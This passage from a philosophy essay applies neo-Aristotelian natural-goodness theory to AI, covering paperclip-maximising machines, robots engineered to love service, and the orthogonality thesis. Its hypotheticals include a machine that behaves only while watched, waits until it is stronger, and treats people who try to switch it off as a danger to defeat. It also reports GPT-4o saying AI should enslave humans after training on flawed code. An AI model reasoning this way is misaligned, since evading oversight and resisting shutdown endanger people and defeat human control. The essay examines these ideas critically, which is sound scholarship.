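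Lott can still accept that a kind person might wish seals found their mates less violently, and might even try to train them to do so. But this wish expresses benevolence, a human virtue, so the person is still judging from within the human life form.

Chan tests this reply by comparing his microbe with the real Ebola virus. Suppose both cause the same amount of suffering, but the virus does it to survive and the microbe does it for nothing. A benevolent person who wants to reduce suffering has equal reason to oppose both. Yet Chan thinks the microbe is plainly worse, so our judgment of it can't come from benevolence alone. He adds that Foot and Lott have never shown that the outside standpoint is illegitimate. They have good arguments that an organism's kind helps determine whether it is good, but these don't show that nothing else does.

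The comparison is weaker than Chan supposes. A person who kills for fun is worse than one who kills to eat, but a microbe has no malice. The phrase "for its own sake" encourages us to think of the microbe as the first kind of killer. If we stop thinking of it that way, many of us may find no difference between the two diseases.

Chan's complaint about the missing argument is fairer, but Geach's point about grammar means that Chan also has something to explain. If he calls the microbe bad, he has to say what kind of thing it is a bad example of. He leaves the account of his further standard to later work.

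Geach could accept the answer that we often judge a kind by a wider kind. A model of knife that never cuts properly is a bad kind of knife, because the noun "knife" sets a standard for all the models. For the microbe, the wider noun would be "organism", but organisms as such need only maintain themselves and reproduce, and the microbe does both. For the paperclip makers, the wider noun would be "rational being". If every rational being ought to give some weight to other people's deaths, paperclip makers are a bad kind of rational being, however good each of them is at making paperclips. Thompson, who is willing to be an immoralist about Martians, would deny that "rational being" sets any such standard. The apparent dispute about standpoints therefore depends largely on whether any reasons hold for every reasoner.

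### Whether a kind must be able to last

According to a recent argument, the theory itself limits which descriptions of a life form can be correct. A description has to include how the life form's bearers reproduce, so it can't be correct if living as it prescribes would lead the kind to die out. Suppose someone proposed that mute swans pair for life and that each pair lays only one egg in its lifetime. Each generation would be half the size of the one before, and the swans would die out. So this can't be part of the swan's natural history, and a swan that laid five eggs would not be defective.

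Under this requirement, the standard for a kind can differ from what most of its members do. In the argument's example, most Martians have a special sense that tells them when they have become grandparents, and they then lose control and usually kill their grandchildren. In a few Martians the sense doesn't work, and they attack only if someone tells them about the birth. These few set the standard, because a kind that lived as the majority does would be heading for extinction. Since they attack only when told, dishonesty about births in the family might even be a virtue in Martians.

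Suppose there are 1,000 paperclip makers, each of which builds one replacement before wearing out after ten years. They set aside enough iron for the replacements and turn the rest into paperclips. Their numbers stay the same, so their way of living passes the test. A kind that used up the iron it needed for replacements would fail.

The requirement excludes some harmful final goals, such as turning all matter into paperclips, including the machines themselves, or wiping out every machine and every living thing. But it excludes them only because they would destroy the machines, and harm to anyone else doesn't count. As long as paperclip-making machines needed people to run the power stations, they would have to keep some people alive, much as a farmer keeps cattle. Once the machines could do this work themselves, the requirement would no longer protect any people.

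If a kind can foresee the distant future, its members can be defective for failing to prepare for it. Human beings know about asteroids and could learn to deflect them, so a society that never bothered would be failing by human standards, whereas a bird can't be blamed for what it can't predict. The argument has even worse implications when applied to the paperclip makers, who would be defective if they didn't prepare for the day when the Earth's iron runs out, perhaps by moving to other planets. People who tried to switch them off would be a normal danger of their habitat, and the ability to defeat those people would be an excellence in them, like speed in a deer.

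It is also unclear why the requirement should apply to a designed kind. Destroying itself doesn't make a firework bad, and a factory can go on making more. If the makers' intentions determine what a designed kind is, its members don't have to keep the kind going.

### What human standards can do

Since the theory can't rule out the paperclip makers, its defenders have to accept them as a possible kind and rely on the rest of Lott's reply. People may still judge the machines by human standards and act on that judgment. Health workers had eradicated smallpox by 1980 without first having to show that the virus was defective. Likewise, anyone with ordinary human concern for others has reason to stop the paperclip makers, take them apart and, above all, not build them.

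This is a good answer to the worry that the theory would leave us with nothing to say against such machines, but it gives the machines themselves no reason to change. Suppose an engineer explains to one of them how many people will die if it takes the bridges. The machine may understand her and infer that people will fight back, which gives it a reason to work at night or to leave the bridges alone until it is stronger. If she threatens to switch it off, it has a reason to behave while she is watching. But nothing she says gives it a reason to care about the people, any more than a deer's interest in staying alive gives a wolf a reason to stop hunting. Foot couldn't tell the machine that it was overlooking a reason, as she could tell the cool calculating man, because her reply to him depends on his being human and on human beings needing justice.

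Chan's further standard would not automatically do better. Even if it were simply true that paperclip makers are a bad kind, one of them could accept this and ask what it had to do with its plans, as McDowell's rational wolf asks about the needs of the pack. To answer that question, Chan would need a standard for reasoning, which the argument about microbes doesn't supply.

### Beings that want to serve

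The same theory has awkward results for a much gentler kind. Suppose engineers make a robot that is as intelligent as a person and loves doing laundry. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) defends making such robots. He accepts that they would be persons and that enslaving a person is wrong. But he thinks a slave has to work against its will, and these robots would be doing what they most want to do. They must also have this desire from the start, since he thinks rewriting an existing person's desires would plainly be wrong.

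Petersen argues that Aristotelians are badly placed to object to building robots that love laundry. They can explain why it would be wrong to engineer human beings to love it, because human beings already have their own way of living well and the engineering would lead them away from it. Robots have no way they are naturally meant to live, so a laundry robot would pursue *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for living well, by doing the laundry. Its tastes might seem arbitrary to us, but Petersen compares them to many people's love of dried leaves boiled in water.

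Petersen (2011), in *Designing People to Serve*, responds much as Basl does to the possible objection that the robot's purpose would still really be ours. He argues that an end can come from somebody else and still be one's own. If God had designed human beings, for example, they would still be people with ends of their own.

Petersen then imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that can make a person out of flesh or metal, with any desires the user selects. One button makes a person who most enjoys making other people happy. Natural selection might one day produce human beings like that, and nobody would do wrong by giving birth to one. The Person-o-Matic could make an exact physical duplicate of such a person. If the evolved person is free and leads a good life, Petersen sees no reason to say otherwise of the duplicate, who would be a devoted servant to everyone nearby.

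Petersen is most troubled that a life of doing laundry seems a poor one, without friendship, art or philosophy. He answers that the engineers haven't taken these things away from anybody, because a robot made to love philosophy would have been a different robot.

An Aristotelian might instead find the fault in the engineers. Petersen expects this move and calls it ad hoc, because saying that making servants is wrong because it is vicious explains nothing unless one can name the vice. Bartek Chomanski has argued that the programmers display manipulativeness, which he treats as an Aristotelian vice, and he recalls this objection in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?* (2023). The objection doesn't depend on showing that the servants are unhappy or lack autonomy. Chomanski does not think the wrong is enough to justify making the production of such servants a crime.

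This objection fits Foot's theory well, because it is a criticism of human wills by human standards and doesn't depend on whether the robots' kind is bad. Its weakness is that manipulation normally means bypassing someone's judgment, and the robot has no judgment to bypass before it exists. Chomanski can reply that the programmers' attitude is still the same as a manipulator's. For their own convenience, they decide what another person will want and make sure that person will never seriously consider anything else. That does seem an ugly way to treat someone, but it is more a criticism of the programmers than evidence that the robot has lost anything.

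Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, considers AIs that matter morally, are about as intelligent as people, enjoy serving, could leave whenever they liked, and have no desires unconnected with their service. Such an AI vacuums only because somebody wants a clean room and cooks only because somebody wants to eat. Bales thinks that a being whose aims all come from what others want hardly governs itself. He compares it to Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. She seems to lack self-respect even though, unlike the AI, she has some wishes of her own.

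This argument only partly applies to the laundry robot, since it may love clean clothes without caring whether anyone wants them. So Bales also objects to how willing servants come to exist. He argues that a person is less autonomous if someone implanted desires in them that they can't shed, or shaped their desires without respecting them as an agent. Balistreri (2024), in *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, similarly contrasts programming with education, which leaves children able to criticize and reject what they have learned. On his view, making the robot happy doesn't restore the choice its makers took away.

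Petersen's point that the robot would otherwise not exist doesn't settle whether creating it is wrong. Bales borrows a case from Gregory Kavka in which a couple have a child solely to sell it into slavery. The child might prefer being a slave to never having lived, but most people will still think the couple did something terrible.

A neo-Aristotelian can agree about the child, because human beings need to direct their own lives. It is less clear that a robot needs to, since Foot thought even her nervous Martians might reasonably leave their future to a partner. Bales worries that he may be treating a fact about human psychology as a fact about everyone. He answers that agency itself calls for respect, whoever has it. That standard applies to all rational beings, so Bales needs the same sort of claim as someone who calls the paperclip makers a bad kind.

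### Aristotle's natural slaves

Aristotle tried to describe a kind of person for whom service would be good. In the *Politics*, he argued that some human beings are slaves by nature. He thought they could follow reasoning and carry out complicated tasks but couldn't deliberate about what is worth doing, so they were better off with a master who deliberated for them. He also remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves.

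Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, explain how Aristotle's theory of natural slavery fails on his own evidence. He conceded that nobody could tell a natural slave from anyone else by looking. The people he described spoke, felt pleasure and pain, had some virtues and worked out means to ends. Ober and Tasioulas think he kept the theory because his ideal city needed the labour and he believed that working under supervision damaged a citizen's character. They conclude that we should use AI systems as tools but shouldn't try to build machines with human-like reason. If we did build them, we couldn't rightly use them as tools.

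The lesson doesn't follow from Aristotle's failure alone. His theory was false because the people he called natural slaves were human beings with the same needs as their masters. But engineers might make the kind of being he only imagined. Ober and Tasioulas themselves hold that a being with a different nature would fall under a different morality, and that we can't easily tell what would be good for it. If so, they can't be confident that serving would be bad for it.

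Aristotle's mistake is still a good reason for distrust, because he needed natural slaves to exist and then claimed to find them. A company that sells laundry robots has a similar interest in believing that they were made for laundry, and it also writes the description of what they are. Suppose one of its robots starts leaving the washing in the machine and asks for violin lessons. By the company's description, the robot is defective and should be repaired. But the robot is now a person who wants to play the violin, and Petersen, who defends making such robots, thinks it wrong to rewrite an existing person's desires against their will. On his view, the company would have to leave the robot as it is, even if it is a bad laundry robot.

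## What natural goodness implies for the orthogonality thesis

A laundry robot that would rather play the violin is harmless. A highly intelligent machine that cared only about paperclips would not be, and if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true, such a machine could exist. People who find this incredible often reply that nothing so intelligent would have such an irrational goal. The reply runs together three claims:

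1. Irrationality: some final goals are irrational, so an agent that has them is reasoning badly.
2. Impossibility: a highly intelligent agent could not have such goals.
3. Improbability: a highly intelligent agent is unlikely to have such goals.

Foot's theory directly supports only the irrationality claim, and she argued for that claim only in the case of human beings. When she calls a way of living defective, she assumes that someone could live that way, since a standard that nothing could fail would be of little use. Whether that person could also be highly intelligent depends on what "intelligent" means.

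The theory gives even less support to the improbability claim. Natural-history judgments are not claims about frequency, as the umbrella jelly's eggs showed, so neo-Aristotelians in particular shouldn't infer that a goal is rare just because it is a defect.

Bostrom's thesis contradicts only the impossibility claim. It doesn't imply that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, or that an intelligent machine with decent goals would be a fluke, though the word "orthogonal" can suggest this. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a more modest lesson, that skill at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. So if agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, we shouldn't be extremely confident, before deploying a new agent, that it will be an exception.

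### What Bostrom means by intelligence

Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" in *The Superintelligent Will* to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers mean more by it. He illustrates this with a man from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, pain bothers him as much as on any other day. But when he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on another day.

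Suppose this man needs an operation (not Parfit's example). He compares surgeons, negotiates a good price and books it for a Tuesday. Then he refuses the anaesthetic, because it might give him a slight headache on Wednesday. His planning is excellent, but Parfit argues that his preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, and says only that the man isn't necessarily unintelligent, even if he lacks a sensitivity to "objective reason" that full rationality requires.

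Foot could agree with Parfit, since human beings need to look ahead, and that includes future Tuesdays. She still wouldn't have to disagree with Bostrom about this man, because someone who is a bad reasoner in her sense can be a skilful planner in Bostrom's.

Bostrom treats morality in the same way. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent could be excellent at planning but lack the faculty needed to understand them. His argument also doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, because an agent's beliefs might incline it towards justice while a stronger standing desire overrode them.

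He chose a thin definition because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and knowing how well a system plans helps more with that than knowing whether its goals deserve to be called rational.

Bostrom allows exceptions, which is why he writes "more or less any" goal. For example, a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence*, a longer defence of the thesis, also excludes goals too complicated for an agent to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. None of these exceptions depends on whether a goal is decent.

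### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Bostrom's "intelligence" is roughly what Aristotle calls cleverness in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, the ability to achieve whatever goal we have set ourselves. Aristotle considers cleverness praiseworthy if the goal is noble, but "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. In his view, practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a grasp of the right ends. Only a good person has that grasp, because wickedness makes people mistaken about the ends from which their deliberation starts.

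Nobody can be practically wise without being good, but a bad man can be clever. Aristotle says that such a man will reach by calculation what he set out to get, and in one sense will have deliberated correctly, though "he will have got for himself a great evil". A nephew who poisons his uncle for the inheritance might pick a poison whose effects look like illness, buy it in another town and answer the police calmly. All of this takes skill, and a cleverer nephew would be more likely to get away with it.

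An Aristotelian therefore already accepts that someone can be skilled and still have bad ends. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a later version of Armstrong's paper, gives real examples, including Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who mailed bombs to people, and Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's biological-warfare experiments on prisoners.

Aristotle's clever villain uses his cleverness for terrible ends, but he presumably wants human things such as money, power or pleasure. Bostrom makes the stronger claim that an intelligent mind could care only about paperclips, and nothing in Aristotle's account shows that. Bostrom argues that an artificial mind need not share the concerns evolution gave us, such as those about food, injury and reputation. He also thinks a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, would be easier to build into an AI than human values.

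Practical wisdom might not make an AI safe for us either. Aristotle observes that what is healthy or good differs between human beings and fishes, and he concludes that what is practically wise differs too. He notes that people call even some animals practically wise if they show foresight about their own lives. An AI that was practically wise for its own kind might live well in a way that was bad for people.

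### Trying to get more from the theory

One could support the impossibility claim by counting practical wisdom as part of intelligence. Müller and Cannon (2021) come close to this in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. The usual argument for existential risk, as they reconstruct it, has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. In their view, the first premise relies on general intelligence, which is like ours but greater, whereas the second is true only of instrumental intelligence. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

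Müller and Cannon also doubt that the thesis is true of general intelligence. Human beings can reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to ask whether it was worth doing. They see no reason why a far greater intelligence could not ask the same question, or would ignore the answer.

However, reflection needs a standard. On Thompson's view, a Martian could reflect perfectly and find no reason to be just. A machine whose kind lived by making paperclips might reflect for years and find fault only with how slowly it had pursued that end. Including practical wisdom in intelligence would therefore rule out murderous goals only if some reasons, such as a reason not to kill, held for every reasoner. Foot's theory doesn't supply that premise, and Thompson rejects it in the case of justice.

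*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes intelligence from wisdom, much as Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom. On its definitions, intelligence optimises for a goal and wisdom governs whether the goal deserves to be optimised for, so the orthogonality thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. The paper adds that there are benchmarks for intelligence but only case-based evidence for wisdom. Top marks in coding and mathematics are therefore mainly evidence of a model's cleverness.

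The impossibility claim might instead rest on Thompson's premise that only living things think. Francis Heylighen gives an argument of this type in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), tracing values to the need of living things to keep themselves going. A thirsty animal will travel far to find water, whereas a river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself. He thinks language models are more like the river, because they produce text for other people and take their goals from users' prompts. If only living things can have minds, and living things have goals that suit their way of living, a mind with an arbitrary goal may be impossible.

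A system can be dangerous without counting as intelligent. Suppose a program empties thousands of bank accounts. A philosopher might show that it was not intelligent because it lacked practical wisdom, or that it never had a thought because it was not alive, but the customers would still have lost their money. Bostrom allows for systems like this when he mentions an "optimization process" so alien that nothing in it corresponds clearly to beliefs and desires.

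Armstrong suggests replacing "intelligent" with "efficient" to see how much our intuitions depend on the word. It sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all superefficient algorithms designed by humans would accomplish the same task. Müller and Cannon concede that merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

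The argument would make people safer only if it showed that a system without practical wisdom, or without life, would also be less able to do harm. That is a causal claim, and an account of defects in owls and human beings gives no evidence for it.

### The four views compared

Whether an AI's goal can even be irrational depends on what sort of thing the AI is.

| View of the AI | Can its goal be irrational? | Would that reduce the risk? |
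|---|---|---|
| It has its own life form, and we don't know its reasons | Yes, but we can't tell which goals are | No, because a goal that is sound for its kind could be deadly for people |
| It has no life form and no ends of its own | No, only its makers and users can reason badly | No, because ends that people impose can still lead it to seek power |
| Its designers and training supply its form of life | Perhaps, if it can weigh reasons and its goal violates the standard | Only if the standard is decent and engineers correct the AI when it falls short |
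| Self-maintenance or shared human practices supply its standards | Under self-maintenance, a goal can at most be a malfunction; under shared practices, it can be irrational if the AI really takes part | Self-maintenance could increase the risk; shared practices could reduce it if they guide what the AI does |

Calling a goal irrational does not make an AI less likely to pursue it. The risk falls only when something else changes, such as when engineers retrain the model or it comes to care about doing mathematics honestly. Engineers can use a standard to identify what to correct, but they could use a list of things that are bad for people in the same way, without deciding whether the AI was irrational.

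### Dung's defence of the thesis

The improbability claim is about how AI systems acquire their goals, and many people expect intelligence to help them acquire good ones. Citing studies of cognitive deficits in psychopaths, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other. If he is right, engineers could not easily remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general ability.

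Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), replies to Railton and to Müller and Cannon that the orthogonality thesis is about final goals, not moral reasoning. A superintelligence might give the best answers to moral questions, and write excellent ethics papers, without caring what it ought to do. If it cared only about paperclips, it could reconsider that goal but would normally have no motive to change it, since changing it would lead to fewer paperclips. In a summary of the paper, Dung compares this to wanting your football team to win. If you stopped wanting that, you might join the other side, so wanting your team to win gives you a reason to keep wanting it.

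Yet people do revise their final goals. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. The farm boy who chose to hang rather than join the SS is a difficult case for this suggestion, because he presumably kept his drive to survive but acted on something he cared about more. Dung's alternative suggestion, that AI systems, unlike people, may not revise their final goals, is easier to accept.

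The reply works well against Müller and Cannon, because an agent that can question a goal may still have no motive to give it up. It works less well against Railton, because Dung explains why an agent would keep a bad goal it already had, whereas Railton's hypothesis is about what agents come to care about as they learn. If moral sensitivity usually grows with intelligence, few highly intelligent agents would have the paperclip goal. Dung accepts that this would undermine the case for existential risk, even though the thesis would remain strictly true.

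A different objection, from Olle Häggström, starts from moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. If those truths are knowable, a superintelligence would know them. Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If that is also true, the superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

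Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. It doesn't rule out a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine didn't sincerely judge that killing was wrong. "This is not comforting," Dung writes, and much the same point applies to the program that robbed the bank accounts.

*Against Coercion* (2026) revives a version of the realist argument, claiming that an AI that is a genuine moral agent will align with objective values, if there are any, whatever its designers want. Dung's answer applies here too, since a machine that ignored those values might just not be a genuine moral agent. Neo-Aristotelians would also question the argument's assumption that these values are independent of human, extraterrestrial and AI nature.

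Dung's positive case for the thesis draws on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to earn as much reward as possible. Engineers can train systems to be very good at earning almost any reward, however pointless, and some game-playing programs go round in circles indefinitely because that collects points. Fourie notes that a system may also end up competently pursuing something other than its reward. This possibility weakens Dung's inference from rewards to goals but gives no reason to expect better goals. Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could also produce the ability to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only some rewards could, the possible goals of a generally capable AI would be limited.

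Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Dung, but Heylighen's paper is relevant to this open question. Heylighen argues that no agent could work by checking every possible course of action against a single goal. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game can go in roughly 4 × 10^88 ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can be written in 10^2000 ways. People cope by using their values to pick out what is relevant, and Heylighen thinks language models absorb those values from human writing along with knowledge. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models, and that the probability of one suggesting feeding human flesh into a paperclip factory is zero.

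The arithmetic shows that a capable agent needs shortcuts, but not that kindness must be one of them. Chess programs need shortcuts for the same reason, and they beat the best human players while pursuing only a win. Understanding what matters to people doesn't require kindness either, since a good swindler must understand it very well. And after researchers trained GPT-4o on code with hidden flaws, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, so zero is too low an estimate.

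Competition between AI systems might also affect which goals last. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible but argues that it would probably lose to its rivals. As its understanding of physics changed, it would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip, and rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would not have to do this. Even if this is right, it is not reassuring, because the post predicts that the winners will care about neither paperclips nor human morality. The post also concedes that a system with a stupid goal might need to win only once, if it could then stop rivals from appearing.

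In an essay in The Gradient, Grietzer is more hopeful about which values would survive. If a government set up a secret police to protect democracy, the force might grow until it distorted the government, whereas promoting democracy by democratic means strengthens the habits that democracy needs. Grietzer expects AIs that promote honesty honestly to be similarly stable under training, and calls the prospects for a safe AI mathematician of this type "good, but not simple". But he allows that agents that simply maximise a goal may be an equally natural type, so developers could end up building one of those.
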